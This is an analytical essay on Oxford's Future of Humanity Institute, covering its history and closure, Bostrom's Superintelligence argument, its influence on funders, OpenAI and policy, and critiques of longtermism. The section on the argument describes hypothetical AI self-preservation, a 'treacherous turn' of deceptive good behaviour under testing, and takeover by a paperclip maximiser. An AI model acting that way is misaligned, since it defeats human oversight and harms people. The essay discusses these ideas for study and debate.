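# The Future of Humanity Institute: its influence on AI safety and policy, and its critics

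## The institute, the argument of Superintelligence and its reception

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and how new technology might ruin them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its best-known work is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularised the idea that a machine far more capable than people could escape their control and end human civilisation.

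Much of FHI's work concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Longtermism and effective altruism both developed in close connection with the institute. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the main one. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and cost-effectiveness reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, was a senior researcher at FHI.

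### Nineteen years at Oxford

FHI began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because an EU grant funded it. Sandberg (2024) dates the turn to AI to around 2010 in the institute's own final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk the year before, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI circulated an early draft at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk. Funding came in faster after the book was published, and the foundation Open Philanthropy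 eventually became the largest donor. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's home within the university, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. FHI mostly could not replace the researchers who left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.

FHI's people blame obstruction by the university. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and reports that getting one small, already approved grant into FHI's account took 308 emails. During the pandemic, a donor offered to expand an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, but the expansion never happened because the university's procedures made the money too hard to accept.

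Others, including some from FHI, blame how FHI dealt with the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The irritants Ough lists include staff travelling without risk assessments and the faculty still paying for a visitor's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote in his letter to Bostrom that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg, who also complains about the faculty, concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

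Oxford has said very little. Its statement mentions a regular review of research structures, and the faculty's chair declined to talk to Ough. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that a racist email he wrote in 1996, which surfaced in 2023, had played no part. Most of the testimony therefore comes from FHI's side, which makes that side's admissions more telling. The two accounts, of a slow, rule-bound faculty and of a director who did not want to spend his time placating it, are also fairly easy to reconcile. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group with similar interests in the same faculty, outlived FHI, which suggests that the rules alone did not cause FHI's closure, though the group's work looked much more like ordinary academic philosophy.

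### The argument

By superintelligence Bostrom means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. He commits himself to no date for its arrival. His case that the first such system could be fatal runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). A very clever machine need not be a benevolent one.

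2. Agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, because those means help with nearly any goal (instrumental convergence).

3. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, could be fast, taking days or months. People would then have little time to correct a mistake, and one system might pull ahead of every rival.

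4. An AI with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak, and to stop once nobody could prevent it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

5. Developers therefore have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals they intend, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The standard illustration of the argument comes from an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence gives it no reason to drop this goal, because it judges every option, including a change of goal, by how many paperclips will result. It seeks survival and power, including control of metal and energy, only because they help it make more paperclips. The Alignment Forum's entry *Paperclip maximizer* explains that such a system would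 increase its own intelligence for the same reason, then use the improvement to improve itself further. If this happens quickly, its makers have no second attempt. While they can still switch it off, its best policy is to run a paperclip factory exactly as they ask. After that, it converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip plants.

In this scenario, people die because they are in the way or might interfere, not because the machine is malicious or has suddenly awakened.

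How fast takeoff would be is the most quantitative part of the book. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio,

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimisation power (roughly, the amount of skilled effort going into improving it) and R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers supply the effort, O grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work on itself, O rises with I. Suppose O = cI, with c a constant. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls as the system gets smarter, say R = k/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c/k)I², and its solution reaches infinity in a finite time. But if the easy improvements run out and R climbs as I², intelligence grows only with the square root of time, even with the machine working on itself around the clock. The same feedback loop gives an explosion or a crawl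 depending on R, which nobody in 2014 knew how to measure. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff more likely than a slow one. In the 2003 paper he had already suggested that the last stretch might take "days rather than years".

The treacherous turn matters because it weakens the obvious remedy of testing the system first. One would expect good behaviour in a test equally from an AI with good goals and from an AI with bad goals that understands its position, so passing the test gives no reason to believe the goals are good rather than bad. This holds only if the system is capable enough to see the point of pretending. A less capable system might reveal its bad goals earlier, so the argument leaves room for warning signs in a slow takeoff.

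The steps are not equally secure. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and doesn't by itself show which goals engineers are likely to produce. The argument depends more on instrumental convergence, which implies that a wide range of goals would end badly for people, but also assumes an agent that consistently pursues a stable goal. Bostrom acknowledged this condition in 2003. He limited his argument that an AI would guard its top goal to systems with "a clearly identified top goal", and he doubted that humans have one. He took this as a reason to build AIs with such a goal, because a system that starts out friendly would then stay friendly.

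FHI originated less of this argument than the book's fame suggests. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965. He wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would design better ones still, producing an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, if it were docile enough to let people keep control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, was writing about how to give an AI lasting "friendliness" from 2001, and Bostrom's 2003 paper cites him on that and on the difficulty of keeping a superintelligence confined. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out most of the idea of instrumental convergence, arguing that AIs with widely differing goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals.

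*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published two years before the book, set out the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as explicit claims with supporting arguments. Sandberg says that FHI "formalized many discussions" in the young AI safety community, which seems about right. FHI contributed most of the vocabulary and the analysis of takeoff, and it assembled scattered ideas into one case that an outsider could read. Some of the emphasis changed over time. The 2003 paper concludes that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other dangers such as nanotechnology. Bostrom returned to the question of timing in a 2026 paper.

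### Musk, Gates and Altman

In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom says that one of his aims for the book was to draw attention to how momentous success in AI would be. It got that attention quickly. On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and urged great care with it. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced this tweet and a second, in which Musk hoped that humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". ABC News covered the warning the next day in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014), before the book was out in the United States.

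In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from technology, for research on keeping AI beneficial. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the first round of grants. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for work on AI safety. Musk's interest in the subject predated the book. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, which reported the tweet, noted that he had already invested in Vicarious, a company working towards human-level AI. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he made such investments to keep an eye on a technology he thought might turn dangerous. The pledge also came in the same month as a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, which the Future of Life Institute organised and FHI members attended. The book probably strengthened a worry Musk already had and gave him arguments for it.

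Answering questions from the public on Reddit on 28 January 2015, Bill Gates wrote that he was concerned about superintelligence, agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". That March, he recommended Bostrom's book at the Boao Forum in China. His public support seems to have led to very little. Sam Altman wanted Gates on the governing board of the laboratory that became OpenAI, and in October 2015 still hoped he would donate, according to the court exhibits that Field describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Gates was not among the backers OpenAI announced that December.

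In February 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he called Bostrom's book "the best thing I've seen" on the topic. On 25 May he emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December.

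A founder of OpenAI had read the book, admired it and shared its central fear shortly before he proposed the laboratory, but it is much harder to show that he proposed it because of the book. The 2015 exchanges between Altman and Musk, as Field summarises them, concern staffing, money, control of the laboratory and Google, and do not mention Bostrom. The exchanges do show the same worry, since Altman wrote in June that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk in November called AI "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" and said that he ought to act on that belief. Musk's phrase recalls Bostrom, who had been writing about existential risks since 2002, but by late 2015 it was in common use.

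In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, Musk traced the company to a 2015 argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he said, meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. His account should be treated with some caution, because he gave it eleven years later and it helped his case. The jury rejected the suit the following month, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Still, the 2015 emails partly support Musk's account, since they show that Google was the immediate reason for founding OpenAI.

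The clearest trace of the argument dates from January 2016, a few weeks after the launch, when a correspondent sent Musk a blog post criticising OpenAI's plan to share its research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied that if takeoff were "hard" (that is, fast) and safe AI were more difficult to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the technology came closer. Musk answered "Yup". Reasoning that Bostrom had done much to spread was bearing on a decision about secrecy, although it had reached them through a blog. OpenAI was in some respects an odd response to the book, because Bostrom warns in it that rival developers in a race will be tempted to skimp on safety.

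### What AI researchers said

Many people who built AI systems were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that nobody can do useful work on a problem whose nature depends on technology that does not exist yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, later replied that AI companies were trying to reach human-level AI, so a better analogy was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

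Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed experts about superintelligence in March 2016. On his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked its 193 fellows, a group elected for distinguished work, when they thought the field would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He was also responding to a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, and he had reason to complain about it, since only 29 of its respondents came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors.

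Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who joined FHI the following year, replied in the same magazine in November. They argued that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but reported the answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. Russell himself was one of the 54 fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", yet he was worried about superintelligence. They added that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being near. They also noted that more than half of the respondents in the Müller and Bostrom survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

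Dafoe and Russell were right on the headline claim, because a researcher can expect superintelligence to be decades away and still want someone to study the risk. The poll does show that in 2016 hardly any leading researchers expected superintelligence within 25 years, and that a quarter rejected the premise altogether. Its sample was better than Bostrom's, though fewer than half of the fellows answered. These results are evidence about urgency, which was also the subject of Ng's complaint.

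*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb in October 2016, is one of the clearest attacks on the argument itself. Cegłowski grants much of it, including that minds are physical and that nothing caps intelligence at the human level. He disputes the rest, mostly with jokes. He questions orthogonality by arguing that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a real paperclip maximiser might spend its days writing poems about paperclips. His counterexample to instrumental convergence is his old roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. To dispute the idea that intelligence brings power, he imagines Stephen Hawking failing to talk a cat into a carrier.

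The roommate example fairly shows that intelligence need not come with ambition, but Bostrom's claim concerns agents that maximise something, which the roommate did not. The cat example shows that greater intelligence does not guarantee control in every encounter, but not that cats are safe from humans in general. Cegłowski also argues that people cannot build even a secure webcam, so they have no hope of designing a value system that stays fixed through thousands of rounds of self-modification. This arguably helps Bostrom's side, since he could accept it and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

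Cegłowski also takes what he calls the outside view, judging a belief by the people who hold it and how they behave. A movement of very clever people who promise immortality, warn of apocalypse and ask for money looks to him like a religion, and he thinks a sensible person should be wary of it even if they can't refute its argument. This has some merit as a reason for caution, particularly for people who know they are easily persuaded, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

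Cegłowski's most substantial objection concerns how AI was being built. He observed that progress in 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. The trained networks were opaque and had no part that a machine could repeatedly tweak to make itself smarter "short of retraining on even more data". A young AI also would not learn about the world much faster than the pace of the people and events it had to learn from. In Bostrom's terms, Cegłowski was saying that recalcitrance was high and would stay high. He was also saying that the system in the paperclip story, with its explicit goal and editable source code, did not much resemble anything engineers were making.

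## How FHI's ideas reached funders and governments

Cegłowski distrusted a movement that asked for money, and it had already raised some by the time he spoke in Zagreb. FHI had no authority over anyone and, for most of its history, little money. Its ideas had practical effects mainly because donors adopted them and former staff moved into laboratories and government. Most of those ideas were also available elsewhere, so assessing FHI's influence at each point means considering what would probably have happened without it.

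### Effective altruism and its turn to existential risk

While working at FHI, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, one of effective altruism's first organisations, whose members pledge 10% of their earnings to charities they consider effective. He promised to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. He initially argued that some health programmes in poor countries do many times more good per pound than others, so a donor who doesn't compare them can, in Sandberg's summary, easily lose 99% of the possible benefit.

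In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), a hostile account, Crary notes that effective altruism first concentrated on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms, and calls longtermism an outgrowth of it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) also describes how members' views of the "best" way to improve the world shifted. Ord's method made the shift easy, because anyone who ranks causes by the good each pound does, and who counts future generations, will tend to put existential risk first, even if the chance of reducing it is small. Bostrom had made that comparison in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, two years before FHI opened.

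Effective altruism also influenced FHI. Sandberg credits it with FHI's habit of choosing topics by asking what work would go undone if FHI didn't do it.

From 2021, FHI also shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*, the university leased about half of it for FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, and the Centre for Effective Altruism leased the rest. Open Philanthropy put $776,271 towards the new office and later gave £1.5 million for the space FHI shared with other longtermist groups. Ough describes people from the building flying back and forth to the Bahamas in the summer of 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning a large programme of longtermist giving there. His business collapsed that autumn, and the fraud behind it damaged the reputations of those associated with him, including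 FHI. The shared office is good evidence of how close the two groups were, but it can't have caused the effective altruism movement's change of priorities, which was well under way before anyone moved in.

Effective altruists would probably have turned to existential risk without FHI, though more slowly. In 2007, when FHI had only a handful of researchers, people in New York were already making the case for AI risk to Holden Karnofsky, who had just co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. But they pointed him to Bostrom's argument, and the writing he associated with them first appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI had helped start the year before. It is harder to imagine the idea spreading without Bostrom than without the institute. FHI also tied the idea to Oxford, which must have helped with people who might otherwise have dismissed it as an internet enthusiasm.

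### How Open Philanthropy came to fund AI safety

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, published an unusually full record of how he changed his mind about AI.

Writing for GiveWell in 2010, Karnofsky said he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that many people laughed the discussion off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, was a good place to send money. He gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He doubted the organisation's competence and had two main objections to its argument.

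The first concerned its plan to design a superintelligence with a "Friendly" goal. Even if the designers had a proof that the goal was safe, and 100 brilliant experts had checked it, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them first.

The second was a distinction between tools and agents. Google Maps considers many routes, scores them and displays the best. It doesn't then drive the car. An agent would do the same calculation and carry out the result. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software works as a tool or could easily be made to, that a tool has no reason to trick its user, and that the Singularity Institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. If he was right, instrumental convergence would apply only to a kind of machine that nobody needed to build. (FHI later published a much fuller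 version of this thought, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, in 2019.)

Both objections rested on a guess about experts. Hardly any computer scientists endorsed the Singularity Institute's concerns, and Karnofsky assumed they had good counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state. He gave up this guess between 2013 and 2015, as he explains in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks but had no concrete reasons for dismissing them. He says his "most dramatic update" on the question came from the reception of *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message very similar to the Singularity Institute's, though more clearly and carefully stated, and he expected AI researchers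 to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and none of the researchers he saw used his distinction between tools and agents.

So the book changed Karnofsky's mind more through its reception than through its reasoning, most of which he already knew. That is somewhat weak evidence, because praise from public figures isn't expert judgment, and experts may have many reasons not to rebut a popular book. Karnofsky did try to check. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 case for making AI a priority, reports that the foundation had asked 35 researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent people it thought likely to be highly sceptical had declined to talk.

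The foundation's 2016 case for funding this work used its three usual tests. Karnofsky considered AI important because he saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He considered it neglected because he knew of no other large private donor in the area except Musk, who was by then occupied with OpenAI. The third test was whether anything useful could be done so early. Doubt about this had long been his main reservation, but conversations about open technical problems had eased it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) confirms that his change from sceptic to advocate was "a major factor" in the foundation's decision to fund this work.

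He also listed the worry that the foundation was in an "echo chamber" with its closest advisers and the effective altruism community. This worry had some basis. Nick Beckstead had moved from FHI to the foundation. While there, he shared a house with Karnofsky and investigated the main grants to FHI in 2017 and 2018. Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired to work on AI safety, surveyed the field for the foundation in 2015. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), he introduces himself as the foundation's programme officer for the subject.

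Despite Beckstead's involvement, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its doubts about FHI alongside its praise when it gave the institute £1.6 million in March 2017. It thought that FHI's junior researchers got little supervision, and that the institute had limited experience of policy work and limited technical skill in machine learning. It also thought that much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose research already had funding, so extra money might add comparatively little. About £1 million of the grant went into reserves, which was roughly what FHI then spent in a year.

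The 2018 award was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists it as up to £13.4 million over three years (Sandberg gives £13.3 million), partly conditional on successful hiring. The largest portions were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity and AI governance. Sandberg says it was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history at the time, but that much of it remained unspent because the faculty lacked the capacity to process new hires even before the hiring freeze. The eight grants to FHI in Open Philanthropy's database total about $20.4 million.

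That is now a small sum in this field. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 17 times what it gave FHI in total.

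Without FHI, the foundation would probably still have made AI a priority, perhaps a year or two later. Karnofsky had begun a brief investigation in January 2014, months before the book appeared, and by June he already suspected that researchers' inaction was unjustified. He counts the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as another major influence on his thinking. The rise of deep learning also made agents seem easier to build than he had thought, and their workings harder to inspect. But the conference was not fully independent of FHI, since it drew on FHI's people and on the attention the book had attracted.

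### The governance programme and FHI's alumni

FHI mostly hired on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of its hires. Many former staff moved to other organisations because of this policy and, later, the hiring freeze.

FHI's biggest team worked on AI governance. Allan Dafoe set up the Governance of AI Program in 2017, reasoning that a technical solution to AI safety would be of little use if companies and states had no incentive to adopt it. Sandberg writes that with the programme and its first research agenda, "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". In a 2018 report, Jeffrey Ding examined China's AI capabilities and corrected several common misconceptions about the country's competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance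 to share any extraordinarily large profits. In 2021 the programme left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Dafoe went to Google DeepMind, where he has directed work on frontier safety and governance. Jade Leung, part of the original governance team, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who represented FHI at a UN meeting on biological weapons in 2017, was working at Coefficient Giving in 2026. Carrick Flynn, who had a Yale law degree but started at FHI as a volunteer doing basic office work, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary. MIT Technology Review calls him effective altruism's first political candidate.

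Jan Leike led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. After leaving FHI, he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Every major chatbot has depended on some version of it. The method was developed at DeepMind and OpenAI, so FHI can claim only to have employed one of its inventors. FHI has a better claim to the work of Owain Evans, who built a widely used test of whether language models give truthful answers with two scholars from FHI's training programme. Evans now runs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley.

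The success of FHI's alumni is weak evidence of its influence, because it selected very able people who were already interested in its subjects. Dafoe had defended Bostrom's argument in print before he joined. Leike would very likely have ended up at a leading laboratory anyway. FHI's effect is more plausible in governance, where a young researcher in 2017 could find few other employers. The nearest alternative was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012, but its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had come from FHI.

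### Advice to governments

FHI's contacts with officials began early and were mostly modest. Beckstead and Ord wrote a chapter on existential risk for the UK government chief scientific adviser's annual report in 2014. On 7 October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in New York about AI and international security. Sandberg says he was invited to address the General Assembly, while Ough says he briefed a committee, which seems closer to the scale of the event. At least eight people connected with FHI, including Bostrom, Ord and Dafoe, gave presentations to the UK Parliament. Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government departments to advise on technology.

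Invitations of this kind show that officials were willing to listen. Policy is a harder test, and the best case for applying it is *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks that FHI researchers wrote with colleagues from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and elsewhere. A minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned it favourably in a speech. Its recommendations fared as follows:

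- The report called for a government chief risk officer with an office to oversee how departments manage extreme risks. In December 2022 the government instead announced a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, a weaker post.

- It wanted suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen all orders for dangerous pathogens. The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance was voluntary.

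- It wanted Britain to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised to maintain human political control of the weapons, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. That leaves room for some AI in the system.

In each case the government moved in the direction the report recommended but did not go as far. Even these steps are difficult to credit to FHI, because COVID-19 had just given ministers a strong reason to care about resilience and other bodies were pressing for similar measures, including a House of Lords committee that also recommended a chief risk officer in December 2021. The report probably made the options more concrete for officials who were already looking for them.

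In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2021, Prime Minister Boris Johnson compared humanity to a reckless sixteen-year-old and cited Ord's remark, from his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". The speech is the most quoted sign of FHI's reach, but it is also one of the weakest, because Johnson was using the remark to urge other countries to cut carbon emissions before the Glasgow climate summit, a cause that already had plenty of advocates.

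FHI's vocabulary has spread further than its recommendations. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Bostrom defined superintelligence only as an end point, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. That is enough for a philosophical argument but awkward for a ban meant to take effect before anyone reaches that point. The precursor list makes the bill much broader, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill's use of the word "superintelligence" doesn't show that its sponsors took anything from Bostrom, because AI companies were also using the word by 2026 and a legislator could have picked it up from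 them.

### The charge of undue influence

In autumn 2023, as Britain prepared to host the first international summit on AI safety, *Politico* published two investigations into the network around effective altruism. One, on London, reported that people with ties to the movement were shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. The other, on Washington, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics quoted in the Washington article feared that the network was steering politicians towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also thought that strict licensing rules would benefit leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funders.

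Horizon responds that it is non-partisan and takes no positions on policy, and that its funders do not choose the fellows or where they work. Outside funding for congressional fellows is also not new, since scientific societies have paid for them since the 1970s. By 2023, politicians could also hear about the risk of extinction without a foundation's help. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, were warning of it publicly, and ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI.

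The reply answers the suggestion of a conspiracy better than it answers the problem of concentrated funding. A single foundation had paid for much of the research that defined the risk, many of the groups advising on it and some of the staff working on the response. Such a funder can shape a debate without giving anyone instructions, because people with other priorities are less likely to get jobs in the field. The ties to industry are also real. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and had joined the company by July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

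FHI's part in this was mostly indirect. It trained some of the people and supplied many of the arguments, but it was shrinking by the time Washington and London took up the subject, and it had no role in running Horizon. Karnofsky had anticipated a version of the problem in 2016. He thought regulating AI would probably be unhelpful at that stage, and he worried that people the foundation paid to talk about AI misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, and so bring on regulation too early.

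## Objections to FHI and to longtermism

The usual case for prioritizing existential risk over poverty or disease depends on giving future generations a lot of weight. The argument for doing so goes back to a paper by Bostrom, and critics have disputed nearly every step of that argument.

### The astronomical waste argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have at least outlined, a structure around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could run about 10³⁸ simulated people at once, so each century of delay loses roughly that many lives, or 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation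 can be a person, Bostrom also counted only biological humans, at ten billion per star, and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from this that avoiding extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would lose only a small share of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. In a 2013 paper he made a similar argument that assumes no space travel. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, that comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, so removing one millionth of a percentage point of risk is worth 100 million lives.

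The argument needs at least four premises:

- Creating a worthwhile life is good in itself, just as improving an existing life is.

- A life counts about as much whenever it is lived and however many others there are.

- The right choice is the one with the highest expected value, even when a minute probability is multiplied by an enormous number.

- If humanity gets through its present dangers, it has a reasonable chance of lasting a very long time.

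Bostrom discusses the second premise and shows that the conclusion still follows from a somewhat weaker version of it, for instance one that allows some discounting of the future. He says much less about the fourth premise.

### Thorstad on the value of reducing risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the risks of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, using his considered judgment rather than a model. He put the total risk at one in six. AI accounted for most of it, at one in ten, and engineered pandemics came next at one in thirty. He gave nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together one in 10,000.

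Estimates this high seem to make the case for action stronger. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that they can make it weaker. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at the Global Priorities Institute, accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument and questions the arithmetic. If the risk in every century is r, the expected number of further centuries is

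(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

At Ord's one in six, that gives five centuries, which is a long way short of billions of years.

The value of reducing risk shrinks accordingly. Suppose someone halves the risk in this century only, from one in six to one in twelve. The chance of surviving the century rises by a twelfth, and survival is worth six centuries in expectation (the present one and five more), so the gain is half a century. If the risk had started at 2%, survival would be worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain would again be half a century. By the same calculation, removing one percentage point from Ord's one-in-six estimate is worth about six years of civilisation at its present scale.

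The obvious reply is that risk need not stay so high. Ord thinks humanity is passing through a dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, and could reach safety afterwards. Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument, but only if the period is short and the risk after it is very low. The table gives the value he calculates for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in this century, as a multiple of the value of one present century.

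| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 per century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Greater collective wisdom would help, but nobody has explained how it could cut risk a thousandfold. Settling other planets protects mainly against natural disasters, which Ord already thinks unlikely. He takes more seriously the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord worries mainly about new technology.

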